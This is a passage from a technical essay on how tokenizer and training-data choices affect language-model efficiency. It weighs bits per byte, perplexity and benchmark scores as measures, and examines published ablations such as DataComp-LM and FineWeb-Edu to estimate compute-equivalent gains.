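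Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, propose a different correction. The training data never contains token sequences that the tokenizer would not produce, so any probability the model gives them is wasted. If a share $Z$ of the model's probability falls on sequences that the tokenizer could produce, ruling out the others and rescaling lowers the loss on every text by $-\log_2 Z$ bits. If the model wasted half of its probability, its loss would fall by one bit per document, or 0.001 bits per byte on the 1,000-byte text.

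### Compute, context and the bytes that matter

A larger omission is compute. Bits per byte measures the quality of a model's predictions but not the compute used to train it, and the tokenizer affects both. Suppose networks A and B each have a billion parameters and train on the same 100 billion bytes, and B predicts better. A's tokenizer turns the bytes into 25 billion tokens and B's into 20 billion. By the $6ND$ rule, training A takes $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations and training B takes $1.2 \times 10^{20}$, a fifth less. With as much compute as A, B could train on 125 billion bytes, which would probably improve its predictions further.

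To calculate a compute-equivalent gain for a tokenizer, experimenters must therefore set the target score in bits per byte and measure compute in operations. Giving each model the same documents is not enough, because the number of operations can still differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe models that another researcher, Clara Meister, trained on the same documents in the same order with 85 different tokenizers. Depending on the tokenizer, the documents came to between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens. The models also ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger table of parameters to represent its tokens. Giving each model the same number of tokens is not enough either, because the models then learn from different amounts of text.

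Tokenizers also change how much text a model can use as context. If both models have a context limit of 2,048 tokens, A can use about 8,200 bytes and B about 10,200. Some of B's advantage may come from this longer context. Experimenters can exclude this effect by setting the limit in bytes, or keep the limit in tokens if they consider the longer context a benefit of the tokenizer.

Finally, bits per byte counts every byte of the test text equally, while a benchmark score usually depends on a few choices. Schaeffer and Koyejo make this precise by dividing the loss on a question's correct answer into three terms. The format term is the loss on giving any of the acceptable answers, the decision term is the loss on choosing the correct one among them, and the rendering term is the loss on its exact wording.

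Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and fixed wording. One model gives the four options a total probability of 1/8 and puts half of that on the correct one. The correct answer then has a probability of 1/16 and a loss of 4 bits, 3 from format and 1 from decision. Another model gives the options a total probability of 1/2 but puts only a quarter of that on the correct one and half on a wrong one. The correct answer then has a probability of 1/8 and a loss of 3 bits, 1 from format and 2 from decision. The second model has the lower loss but picks the wrong answer.

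The same thing happens with untrained models. When Schaeffer and Koyejo scored them on the letters of MMLU's answer options, accuracy was 23 per cent at every vocabulary size, while the loss ranged from 4.34 to 10 bits per byte. They also found only weak correlations between bits per byte and benchmark scores among trained models with different tokenizers. They had measured the loss on the text of each benchmark. Tomasz Limisiewicz, a tokenizer researcher whose work they criticise, argued that bits per byte should instead be measured on held-out text from the models' training mixture, where it is a good but imperfect early signal of performance. Schaeffer and Koyejo replied that the sign of the correlation depends on which held-out text is used.

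### Entropy and divergence

The choice of test text matters even more in comparisons of training data, since models trained on different corpora learn to predict different kinds of text. Part of held-out loss comes from the text alone. Suppose that in a collection of letters, "Dear" is followed by "Sir" three-quarters of the time and by "Madam" the rest of the time, with nothing earlier in the letter to show which. The best possible model gives these words probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and its average loss is 0.56 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69. Of that 0.69, 0.56 is the entropy of the text, which no model can avoid, and the remaining 0.13 is the divergence between the text and the model, which better training could remove.

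In general, let $p(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ in the source of the test set and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. Because $\ln q = \ln p - \ln(p/q)$, the expected loss splits into

$$-\sum_x p(x) \ln q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities match the source exactly and positive otherwise. The entropy contains no $q$, so it is the same for every model.

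The irreducible loss $E$ in the scaling laws above estimates this entropy per token. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect it to vary between datasets but not between network designs, and their fits for LSTMs and Transformers both gave values close to 1.9. Nobody can observe the entropy of natural text directly, and the estimates are imprecise. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 1.69, while another group found 1.8 in the same data. A study of two other web corpora produced values from 1.68 to 2.01. $E$ also depends on the tokenizer, because cutting a text into fewer tokens divides the same total entropy among fewer of them.

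Comparing one model's loss on product listings with another's loss on essays cannot show which model is better, because the two kinds of text differ in entropy. If the listings have an entropy of 1.9 nats and the essays 2.4, a model with a loss of 2.5 on the essays is closer to a perfect predictor of its text than a model with a loss of 2.1 on the listings. To correct for this by subtracting the entropies, experimenters would need to know them to within about a tenth of a nat, and published estimates are not that precise. Even with exact entropies, they would learn only how well each model predicts its own kind of text.

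If both models are tested on the same text, its entropy adds the same amount to both losses, so the difference between the losses equals the difference between the divergences. But these divergences measure how close each model is to that particular text. If the text resembles one of the training corpora, the model trained on that corpus has an advantage.

### Two corpora and three test sets

A developer trains one model on raw web text and an identical one on a filtered version of the same crawl. The filter removed much of the boilerplate, such as menus, legal notices and advertisements, and kept explanatory prose. The model from the raw corpus has a loss of 3.00 on boilerplate and 2.60 on prose. The model from the filtered corpus, which has seen less boilerplate and more prose, has losses of 3.20 and 2.40. If a share $w$ of the tokens in a test set are boilerplate, the losses are

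$$L_{\text{raw}} = 2.60 + 0.40w, \qquad L_{\text{filtered}} = 2.40 + 0.80w.$$

| Share of boilerplate in the test set | Loss, raw corpus | Loss, filtered corpus | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 2.88 | 2.96 | raw |
| 50 per cent | 2.80 | 2.80 | tie |
| 30 per cent | 2.72 | 2.64 | filtered |

The models, and how useful they are for explaining things, are the same in every row. Only the test set differs, and it determines which corpus looks better.

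The differences look small but correspond to large amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 to their modern Transformer, with an irreducible loss of 1.9. If those values applied to all three test sets, the developer could convert the losses into compute-equivalent gains:

$$\text{gain} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{raw}} - 1.9}{L_{\text{filtered}} - 1.9}\right)^{1/0.093}.$$

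With 30 per cent boilerplate, the filtered corpus would have a gain of about 3. With 70 per cent, the gain would be 0.43, meaning filtering more than doubled the compute needed to reach the same loss. The exact figures depend on the assumed constants, but under any scaling law with such a small exponent, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large factor in compute.

Testing each model on held-out text from its own corpus would be worse. Suppose the raw corpus is 70 per cent boilerplate and the filtered one is 10 per cent. The raw model then has a loss of 2.88 on its own held-out text and the filtered model has a loss of 2.48, an apparent improvement of 0.40. But the raw model would have a loss of 2.64 on the filtered test set, so 0.24 of the improvement comes from switching to an easier test and only 0.16 from the difference between the models on the filtered test set.

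A loss-based ablation can therefore err in either direction. If people want the model mainly for explanations, a test set of raw web text understates the benefit of filtering. A test set drawn from the filtered corpus favours the filter, because the developer used the same criteria to choose the training text and the test text. C4, like WikiText, would favour corpora similar to itself if anyone used it to compare training data.

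If the filtered model had a lower loss on both boilerplate and prose, held-out loss would rank it first on any mixture of the two, and the choice of test set would affect only the size of its advantage. Separate losses for several kinds of text are therefore more informative than one average. They still measure prediction, though, and experiments comparing corpora have found cases where the ranking by loss differs from the ranking by benchmark scores.

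### When the more accurate model has the higher perplexity

Such disagreements can occur even with one tokenizer and one test set, because perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show this with a model that answers yes-or-no questions. Suppose it is right in a share $a$ of cases and always gives the answer it picks a probability of $c$. Its average loss is

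$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a) \ln(1-c).$$

A model with 80 per cent accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50. A model with 85 per cent accuracy and a confidence of 0.98 has a loss of 0.60, because its loss on each mistake is 3.9 nats. A developer who selected models by perplexity would therefore choose the less accurate one. At a confidence of 0.98, a model needs an accuracy of almost 88 per cent to match the first model's loss.

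Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model can make mistakes that hardly affect its perplexity. Their theorem concerns Transformers that copy a string of zeros and ones, always choosing the more probable symbol. It covers most common kinds of position embeddings, the signals that tell the network where each token stands. Suppose such a model correctly copies every prefix of some infinitely long string, with confidence that stays above 1/2 by a fixed margin. Changing one symbol in a long enough input barely affects the model's predictions, so it reproduces the original string instead of the altered one. The loss from this one mistake is averaged over the whole string. If the model gives each correct symbol a probability of 0.999 and the altered one 0.001, its average loss on 1,000 symbols is only 0.008. If the model were completely certain of the original string, the loss on the altered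 strings would approach zero as they grew longer.

The theorem shows that such inputs exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. To see how often perplexity misleads, the researchers trained a Transformer to determine whether strings of up to 16 symbols contain an odd or even number of ones, and tested checkpoints saved throughout training. On new strings of the same lengths, perplexity predicted accuracy well, with a correlation of −0.94 between log perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 symbols, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities.

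This is a toy task with an extreme change in length, so it does not provide an error rate for language models. But it suggests that perplexity is most reliable when the test text resembles the training text. When two models are trained on different corpora, a test set that resembles one corpus may differ from the other, so this condition may not hold for both models.

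## Experiments that change the tokenizer

Experimenters can measure a tokenizer's value by training models that differ only in their tokenizers and scoring them on tasks. Only a comparison at equal compute leads directly to a compute-equivalent gain, but some studies train the models on the same number of tokens or the same documents instead.

### What the 68 per cent measures

*Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2023) trained 26 models of 2.6 billion parameters, each on 52.6 billion tokens. Twelve used tokenizers built from English text and were trained on an English corpus. Another twelve used tokenizers built from English, German, French, Italian and Spanish text and were trained on a corpus in those languages. These tokenizers differed in algorithm, software library and vocabulary size, which ranged from about 33,000 to 100,000 tokens. The last two models used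 GPT-2's tokenizer, with one trained on each corpus.

On 22 English tasks, the average scores of the English models ranged from 48.7 to 50.8 per cent. The model with GPT-2's tokenizer scored 50.4, higher than those with eleven of the twelve newer tokenizers. Scores did not rise steadily with vocabulary size. The gaps were wider on single tasks, and scores on a set of school science questions ranged from 50 to 59 per cent. Each tokenizer had only one training run, however, so chance may explain part of these gaps. Among the five-language models, the one with GPT-2's tokenizer came last with 39.4 per cent, and the others scored between 40.2 and 41.4. Ali and colleagues did not report bits per byte, so their experiment cannot show whether loss and task scores agree.

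The 68 per cent comes from a separate calculation, in which Ali and colleagues estimated the compute each tokenizer requires per word of training text by multiplying compute per token by tokens per word. A tokenizer built from English text splits German words into many short pieces, so a model needs more steps to process them. On German text, an English tokenizer with 100,000 tokens requires 68 per cent more compute per word than a five-language tokenizer with 50,000. When both have 100,000 tokens, the difference is 59 per cent. On English text, the tokenizer with the highest compute per word in the study requires only 22 per cent more than the one with the lowest, and GPT-2's requires 11 per cent more than the lowest.

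The figure, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as a factor of 1.68, is a weak basis for estimating a historical gain in English models. Developers of English models did not start with tokenizers made for another language, and the differences on English text are much smaller. The calculation also measures the compute needed to read a word, not the compute needed to reach a given score, which is what a compute-equivalent gain measures. A tokenizer that saves a tenth of the compute per word may bring no gain if the model learns less from each word.

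### Vocabulary size

In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024), Tao and colleagues looked for the vocabulary size that gives the lowest loss at a given amount of compute. Their normalised loss, the alternative to bits per byte described above, compares the probability that the model gives each token with the token's overall frequency $u(x_i)$:

$$L_u = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln \frac{p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{u(x_i)}.$$

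If one token in a thousand is "Darwin" and the model gives it a probability of 1/10 where it occurs, each occurrence contributes −4.6 to the score. The score falls as the model makes better use of the preceding text.

A best vocabulary size exists because a larger vocabulary has both a benefit and a cost. Let $N$ be the number of parameters outside the vocabulary, $V$ the vocabulary size, $d$ the number of parameters for each vocabulary entry, $H$ the number of characters in the training text and $f(V)$ the number of tokens per character. Training compute is then roughly

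$$C \approx 6\,(N + Vd)\,H f(V).$$

As $V$ grows, $f(V)$ falls, so the model processes the text in fewer steps. But each further increase reduces the number of steps by less, while $Vd$ keeps rising. The added tokens are also rarer, so the model has too few examples to learn their parameters well.

In experiments with vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 tokens, Tao and colleagues found that larger models do best with larger vocabularies. They predict that the best size is about 40,000 tokens for a model with 3 billion parameters and between 212,000 and 231,000 for one with 70 billion. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Developers have since used larger vocabularies, with 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3.

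Tao and colleagues tested the predictions on tasks by training pairs of models with 2.87 billion non-vocabulary parameters. Both models in each pair used the same compute, and the scores are averages over seven English tasks.

| Training compute | Predicted best vocabulary | Score with 32,000 tokens | Score with predicted vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 24,000 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
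| $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 35,000 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 43,000 | 50.3 | 51.6 |

With the 32,000-token vocabulary, nearly doubling compute from the second budget to the third raised the score by 2.4 points. At that rate, matching the 1.3 points that the larger vocabulary added at the third budget would take very roughly 1.4 times as much compute, and matching the 0.6 points it added at the second would take about 1.2 times as much.

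Both figures are probably too high. The compute formula implies that a vocabulary of 43,000 tokens lets the model process only 1.6 per cent more text for the same compute. The rest of the gain would have to come from better learning with the new tokens, or from chance. Each score comes from a single training run, and the errors reported for the separate tasks imply an uncertainty of about 0.7 points in the difference between two averages.

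Schaeffer and Koyejo raise further objections to the test at the second budget. The fitted law predicts almost exactly the same loss for vocabularies of 32,000 and 35,000, so it gives no reason to expect the higher score. They also found a units error in the released fitting code. Correcting it lowered the predicted best vocabulary from 35,000 to about 20,000, which would make 35,000 slightly worse than the usual 32,000. But the corrected fit barely distinguishes between vocabularies from 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the best size remains uncertain.

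Other studies give mixed evidence on whether vocabularies should grow with compute. In a 2026 study, Limisiewicz and colleagues found that loss is lowest when tokens average about four bytes, and that this optimal length falls slowly as compute grows. Tao's 32,000-token vocabulary already averages four characters per token. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) tested vocabularies of up to 20,000 tokens on Wikipedia text. Larger vocabularies helped small models compress the text but seemed to hurt bigger ones. In 2025, however, Takase and colleagues reported higher task scores with larger vocabularies.

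### Tokens that span several words

Most tokenizers split text at spaces before they apply byte-pair encoding, so a token cannot cover more than one word. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes a tokenizer that first learns an ordinary vocabulary and then drops this restriction, so a frequent phrase such as "as well as" can become one token. The paper reports better scores on a large set of tasks and less compute for text generation, with no change to the network.

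The study compares models of the same size at equal training compute, so its design suits measuring compute-equivalent gain. The two released models have 8 billion parameters each, about three times as many as the models of Ali or Tao. The study also found that bits per byte and task scores ranked the tokenizers differently. Its explanation is that the tokens that decide a task score tend to be among the hardest to predict. If such tokens are rare in ordinary text, they have little effect on the average loss.

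Multi-word tokens shorten the text, so better compression might explain the higher scores. *Unpacking Tokenization* (2024) tested this idea with byte-pair encoding alone. Byte-pair encoding compresses best on the text from which it builds its vocabulary, so the researchers varied that text to produce better and worse compressors. Models whose tokenizers compressed worse had lower task scores. But the tokenizers' vocabulary sizes also varied, which makes it hard to attribute the result to compression.

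The same year, Schmidt and colleagues trained 54 models with 18 tokenizer variants for *Tokenization Is More Than Compression* and found no such relation. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, there is even a weak correlation in the opposite direction in the Schmidt data, with slightly higher accuracy for tokenizers that produced more tokens.

The two results are compatible if a tokenizer that splits text very badly harms a model, while moderate differences between sensible tokenizers matter little. Ali and colleagues' five-language experiment fits this explanation. In the languages other than English, where the tokenizers differed greatly, models whose tokenizers used fewer tokens per word mostly scored higher, but there was no clear pattern in English.

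Shorter sequences also have a disadvantage. A Transformer performs a fixed amount of computation per token, so it does less computation before answering when a problem is encoded in fewer tokens. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) gives this as a reason why stronger compression could lower task scores. It also notes that developers generally split text at spaces to improve task performance, although this makes compression worse.

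### How tokenizers split numbers

In arithmetic, where the tokenizer splits a number matters as well as how many pieces it makes. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every number of up to three digits and splits longer numbers from left to right, so 9876 becomes "987" and "6". If the model then adds 654, the tokens are misaligned, because the 7 in "987" stands for tens and the 4 in "654" for ones. Splitting from the right gives "9" and "876", so "876" and "654" both cover the hundreds, tens and ones. The original Llama model and Google's PaLM avoid the problem by giving each digit its own token.

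In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on addition with numbers split into tokens from the left, as usual, and from the right. They forced the split from the right by adding commas, as in 9,876, and accuracy improved greatly. Errors with the usual split followed regular patterns, and the models could recover much of the lost accuracy by first rewriting the numbers with commas.

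The experiment changed only the prompt, so it cannot show how much training compute a better tokenizer would save. A model trained on right-to-left tokens from the start might gain more, and one trained on left-to-right tokens might overcome most of its disadvantage in arithmetic with enough training. The result does show that changing the tokens can substantially alter a task score when the network and its training are the same.

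Clara Meister's experiment with 85 tokenizers supports a similar conclusion. She found that measures related to compression and token frequencies track bits per byte, while measures of how a tokenizer handles structure, such as digits and line breaks, track task accuracy. An ablation scored by bits per byte could therefore reward the wrong features of a tokenizer.

### Where bits per byte and task scores disagree

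The weak correlations that Schaeffer and Koyejo found between bits per byte and task scores also come from Meister's models. With the loss measured on the text of each benchmark, the correlation was +0.02 for BLiMP, a grammar test, and −0.30 for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. It was −0.22 for MBPP and −0.28 for HumanEval, two sets of programming problems. A negative correlation means that tokenizers with lower bits per byte tended to score higher.

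Noise in the scores accounts for some of this weakness. On MBPP, scores varied only 1.2 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs with the same tokenizer. That much noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.5. But the limit for BLiMP was 0.9, and every observed correlation was less than half the limit for its benchmark.

In one case, bits per byte tracked benchmark scores better when measured on other text. The next table gives the rank correlation between loss and each benchmark score, with loss measured on three kinds of held-out text. The mixed text resembles the training data.

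| Benchmark | Mixed text | Code | Multilingual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.31 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.14 |
| MBPP (programming) | −0.16 | −0.18 | +0.36 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.04 |

Choosing a tokenizer by its loss on the mixed text would usually have given a good one for GSM8K. When two tokenizers had nearly equal GSM8K scores, the one with lower loss scored higher 61% of the time. Loss on multilingual text would have been a poor guide to MBPP, because tokenizers with higher loss on that text tended to score higher. This may be because a vocabulary of limited size has to divide its tokens between languages and code.

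Splitting the loss into format and decision terms helps explain the weak correlations. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated both terms for 49 released models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The format term, which is the loss on giving any of the listed answers, does not affect accuracy, but it accounted for most of the variation in bits per byte between tokenizers. The pattern was clearest on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, where the decision term accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation. Across Meister's tokenizers, accuracy on ARC-Easy had a rank correlation of −0.37 with the total loss on the correct answers and −0.89 with the decision term alone.

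Loss and task scores agreed much better on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the right ending for a short passage, with a correlation of −0.81 between total loss and accuracy. People wrote the correct endings and an older language model generated the wrong ones, so a tokenizer that helps a model predict human writing also helps it pick the right answer. Bits per byte is therefore a good guide to some tasks, especially those that resemble predicting ordinary text.

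In several comparisons from 2026, bits per byte differed between tokenizers more consistently than task scores did. Sander Land trained models with twenty random seeds for each method and found that tokenizers built by pruning a large vocabulary consistently beat byte-pair encoding in bits per byte. The task scores were too noisy to separate most of the methods. Tempus and colleagues reported a tokenizer that lowered bits per byte in every comparison but raised task scores less reliably.

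*Objective vs. Search* (2026) compares four tokenizers to separate the effect of what the algorithm optimises (compression or the probability of the text) from the effect of whether it builds tokens up from small pieces or prunes a large vocabulary. The English tokenizers had vocabularies of 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, and the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Building tokens up gave lower bits per byte in most settings, which differs from Land's result, but neither design choice had a consistent effect on a test of grammatical judgement.

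These results do not support the idea that bits per byte misses large benefits of better tokenizers, because the loss improved while the benchmark scores hardly changed. Either the improvements in loss were too small for noisy benchmarks to detect, or they made no difference to the tasks.

### Models without a tokenizer

Some researchers remove the tokenizer and train models on bytes. Such a model can read any text and copes better with spelling mistakes, but it needs about four predictions where a model with a typical English tokenizer needs one. Many newer designs therefore group the bytes into segments inside the network.

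*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) reports that all its byte-level models with 1 billion parameters reached lower bits per byte than the token-based model but scored worse across the benchmarks. Someone who measured only bits per byte would have concluded that removing the tokenizer was an improvement. The paper suggests a possible reason for the mismatch. With a fixed compute budget, byte-level models do more computation on each passage and so train on fewer passages, which could leave them better at predicting text but with less knowledge to answer questions.

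The comparison does not isolate the tokenizer, because the models also differed in their training objective. Some learned by distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's predictions instead of only the text. Even so, the result goes against the thesis that loss understates the benefits of better tokenizers, since the models with lower loss performed worse on tasks.

### The size of the gain

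In English, the evidence suggests that tokenizer changes since GPT-2 have brought only a small gain. GPT-2's tokenizer was still competitive with newer ones in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, and the tests by Tao and colleagues suggest a factor of at most about 1.4. *SuperBPE* may offer more, but no one has converted its higher scores into compute. The experiments leave out the earlier switch from whole words to parts of words, and nobody has isolated the effect of that switch on task scores. Even the full factor of 1.68 would make up only about 5 per cent of the estimated 22,000× on a logarithmic scale.

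Tokenizers matter more in languages other than English. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer whose rule for finding words broke up Nepali text. With the rule repaired, a 268-million-parameter model reached 0.390 bits per byte on Nepali, compared with 0.408 for the same model trained with the faulty tokenizer and equal compute. The repaired tokenizer let the model train on about three times as much text, which may explain part of the improvement. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, *Beyond Text Compression* (2025) compared tokenizers from published models and likewise found little effect on English tasks but a consistent one on multilingual tasks.

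For code, the saving in tokens is clearer than the gain in scores. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer* reports that the tokenizer of InCoder, a programming model, uses 26 per cent fewer tokens on code than Llama's. If the scores stayed the same, this would save about a quarter of the compute needed to process a given amount of code, a 1.35-fold gain in efficiency. But tests with Meister's tokenizers were too noisy to show whether such savings reduce programming ability. For arithmetic, the tokenizer can have a large effect on scores, but no study has expressed this effect as a saving in training compute.

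Measuring how tokenizers have improved over time would require training models with tokenizers from successive years, with everything else equal. *TokSuite* (2025) comes closest. It compares 14 models of about a billion parameters, trained for the study with tokenizers from existing models, including the multilingual mBERT (2018) and GPT-4o (2024). Models with larger vocabularies tended to score higher. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so those with longer tokens saw more text, and larger vocabularies also added parameters. Most tokenizers had only one training run. *TokSuite* reports the loss divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which it calls bits per byte, so its similar loss curves do not show that the models predicted the text equally well.

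Developers have published little evidence of their own about tokenizers. *Beyond Text Compression* notes that they often borrow one from an existing model, because testing a new one is expensive, and rarely explain the choice. A series of tests would also have to cover several amounts of compute, since the best vocabulary for a 2019 model may not be the best for one trained with thousands of times more compute.

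## Experiments that change the training data

In a data ablation, the experimenter fixes the model recipe, the tokenizer and the number of training tokens, trains one model on each corpus, and compares the models' scores on a set of tasks. Compute is easier to equalize than in a tokenizer test, because changing the corpus doesn't change the number of parameters or the compute per token. Any difference in scores therefore comes from the text or from chance.

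### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) turned this design into a public competition. Entrants start with 240 trillion tokens of web text that Common Crawl collected between 2013 and 2022, and they may change only the data. The organisers supply the training code, the tokenizer and 53 evaluation tasks. Training runs come in five sizes, from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens, which takes nearly 600 times as much compute. The main score, CORE, is an average over 22 tasks on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

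To build a strong corpus of their own, Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments on the successive steps of data curation. The first step is extracting text from web pages. C4 and several other corpora used the extracted text that Common Crawl provides, which includes navigation bars and copyright notices and is about twice as long per page as the output of stricter tools. Switching to a stricter tool raised the CORE score of 1.4-billion-parameter models from 20.7 to more than 24. Li and colleagues then removed spam and repetitive pages with simple rules and deleted near-duplicates. Two deduplication methods gave scores within 0.2 points of each other.

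In the last step, Li and colleagues filtered the documents with a classifier, a small program that scored each document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it to distinguish 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 ordinary web pages, then kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents. How much the classifier helped depended on the examples of good text. The table shows scores for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens.

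| Examples of good text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Instructions and questions with answers | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Web pages from OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |

Selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia lowered the CORE score below that of the unfiltered text, but a loss-based ablation tested on WikiText might well have favoured those pages. The best results came from selecting pages that resemble examples from a collection of instructions with responses and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Part of the gain may arise because these examples resemble benchmark questions. Copies of the test questions do not seem to explain it, because deleting the overlaps that Li and colleagues found with MMLU and HellaSwag did not lower either score.

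Adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to the web text, as a third of the training text, raised the CORE score from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4 but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for the best filtered corpus. Such additions can greatly reduce perplexity on WikiText, as in the experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, yet make models trained on a well-filtered corpus worse at tasks.

Human judgement also did not reliably predict which filter would produce the better training data. Sixteen students and professors of AI rated about 500 documents for their usefulness in training. A filter that used a language model to rate pages matched their ratings more closely than the word-based classifiers did, but it led to a CORE score of about 28.5, while several of the classifiers led to scores above 31.

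### The 10× and 3× estimates

The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a 10× gain in efficiency, but Li and colleagues highlight gains of 6.6× and 7×, both from comparisons with models that Meta released.

The 6.6× figure comes from comparing Llama 3 8B with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline plus code and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.7 per cent on MMLU after 2.6 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 8B scored 66.2 per cent after 15 trillion. The 7× figure comes from comparing Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, with a model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The DCLM-Baseline model was 5 points ahead on MMLU, but it was almost level with Llama 2 on CORE (48.9 to 49.2) and behind on the average of all 53 tasks (31.8 to 34.1).

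These comparisons do not isolate the data, because Meta also used a different recipe and tokenizer. They probably overstate the gain too, because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. Developers train small models this long because small models take less compute to run, but each extra token then improves the model less. A larger model trained on fewer tokens could have reached the same score with less training compute.

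Li and colleagues trained models on three corpora at two scales with the same learning rate. These controlled runs allow a rough estimate without the problems above.

| Corpus | CORE at $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations | CORE at $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 22.1 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama | 23.0 | 35.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 26.3 | 41.0 |

If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, DCLM-Baseline reaches C4's 34.2 at about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a compute gain of 4.3. At the smaller scale, C4 would need about 3 times as much compute to match DCLM-Baseline's 26.3. The gain may therefore grow with compute, but two scales are too few to establish this, and Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore the variation between repeated runs. The learning rate was also too low. A better one widened the gap between DCLM-Baseline and C4 at the smaller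 scale from 4.2 to 6.5 points, which would be a gain of about 5.5 if C4's score rose with compute at the same rate as before.

On CORE, then, the runs support a gain of roughly 3 to 5.5 over C4, well below 10. They agree better with Gundlach and colleagues' other estimate, that most older web corpora are within a factor of 3 of one another. Among the four older corpora that Li and colleagues compared at the larger scale, scores ranged from 34.2 for C4 to 36.9 for RefinedWeb. By the same conversion, C4 would need about twice as much compute to match RefinedWeb.

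MMLU scores are harder to convert into compute, because models of this size trained on weaker corpora score close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With the better learning rate, the classifier raised the MMLU score from 25.5 to 38.3. This increase need not correspond to a large amount of compute, since scores can rise quickly once a model begins to do better than chance.

The benefit of the classifier did not shrink when the recipe improved. The higher learning rate raised the CORE score by 1.4 points without the classifier and by 3.1 points with it. In all five combinations of settings that Li and colleagues tried, DCLM-Baseline also beat RedPajama, which beat C4. These results show no sign that the gains from the recipe and the data overlap, although the gains from the recipe's own components partly do.

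### FineWeb-Edu and Ultra-FineWeb

In 2024, Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection from a larger web corpus, FineWeb. Its developers used a language model to identify pages with educational value. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu and on their own corpus.

| Corpus | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 138 billion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
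| FineWeb-Edu | 276 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 138 billion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 276 billion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

DCLM-Baseline beat FineWeb-Edu on both measures with half the tokens, so its gain in these runs was more than 2x. MMLU scores can also climb steeply with more training. In the table, doubling the training tokens raised FineWeb-Edu's score by 11 points.

However, the size of the difference depends on how the experimenter scores the benchmark, even when the questions are the same. Li and colleagues usually used only the probability that the model gave to each answer's letter, while FineWeb-Edu's developers used software that looks at the probability of each answer's full text. When Li and colleagues scored the two larger models with that software, the MMLU results were similar, but DCLM-Baseline was close to 10 points ahead when they scored letters. The text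 in DCLM-Baseline may have helped the model learn to choose a lettered option as well as learn the facts.

*Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) describes a corpus made by filtering FineWeb further, with about a trillion tokens of English and 120 billion of Chinese. Its developers designed a low-compute test of whether a sample of text improves a model, and used the results to train their classifiers. In small training runs, models trained on the English part did better than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Gundlach and colleagues mention this corpus as a reason to think recent data could have had a larger effect than the older datasets suggest.

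Results from small runs may not carry over to the largest ones, because strict filters discard text that the largest runs may need. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline contains. A developer training on that many tokens would have to repeat the filtered text, accept lower-quality documents or find new sources. Gundlach and colleagues also note that leading models may need so much text that developers have to use some of lower quality.

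### When pruning raises loss and improves task scores

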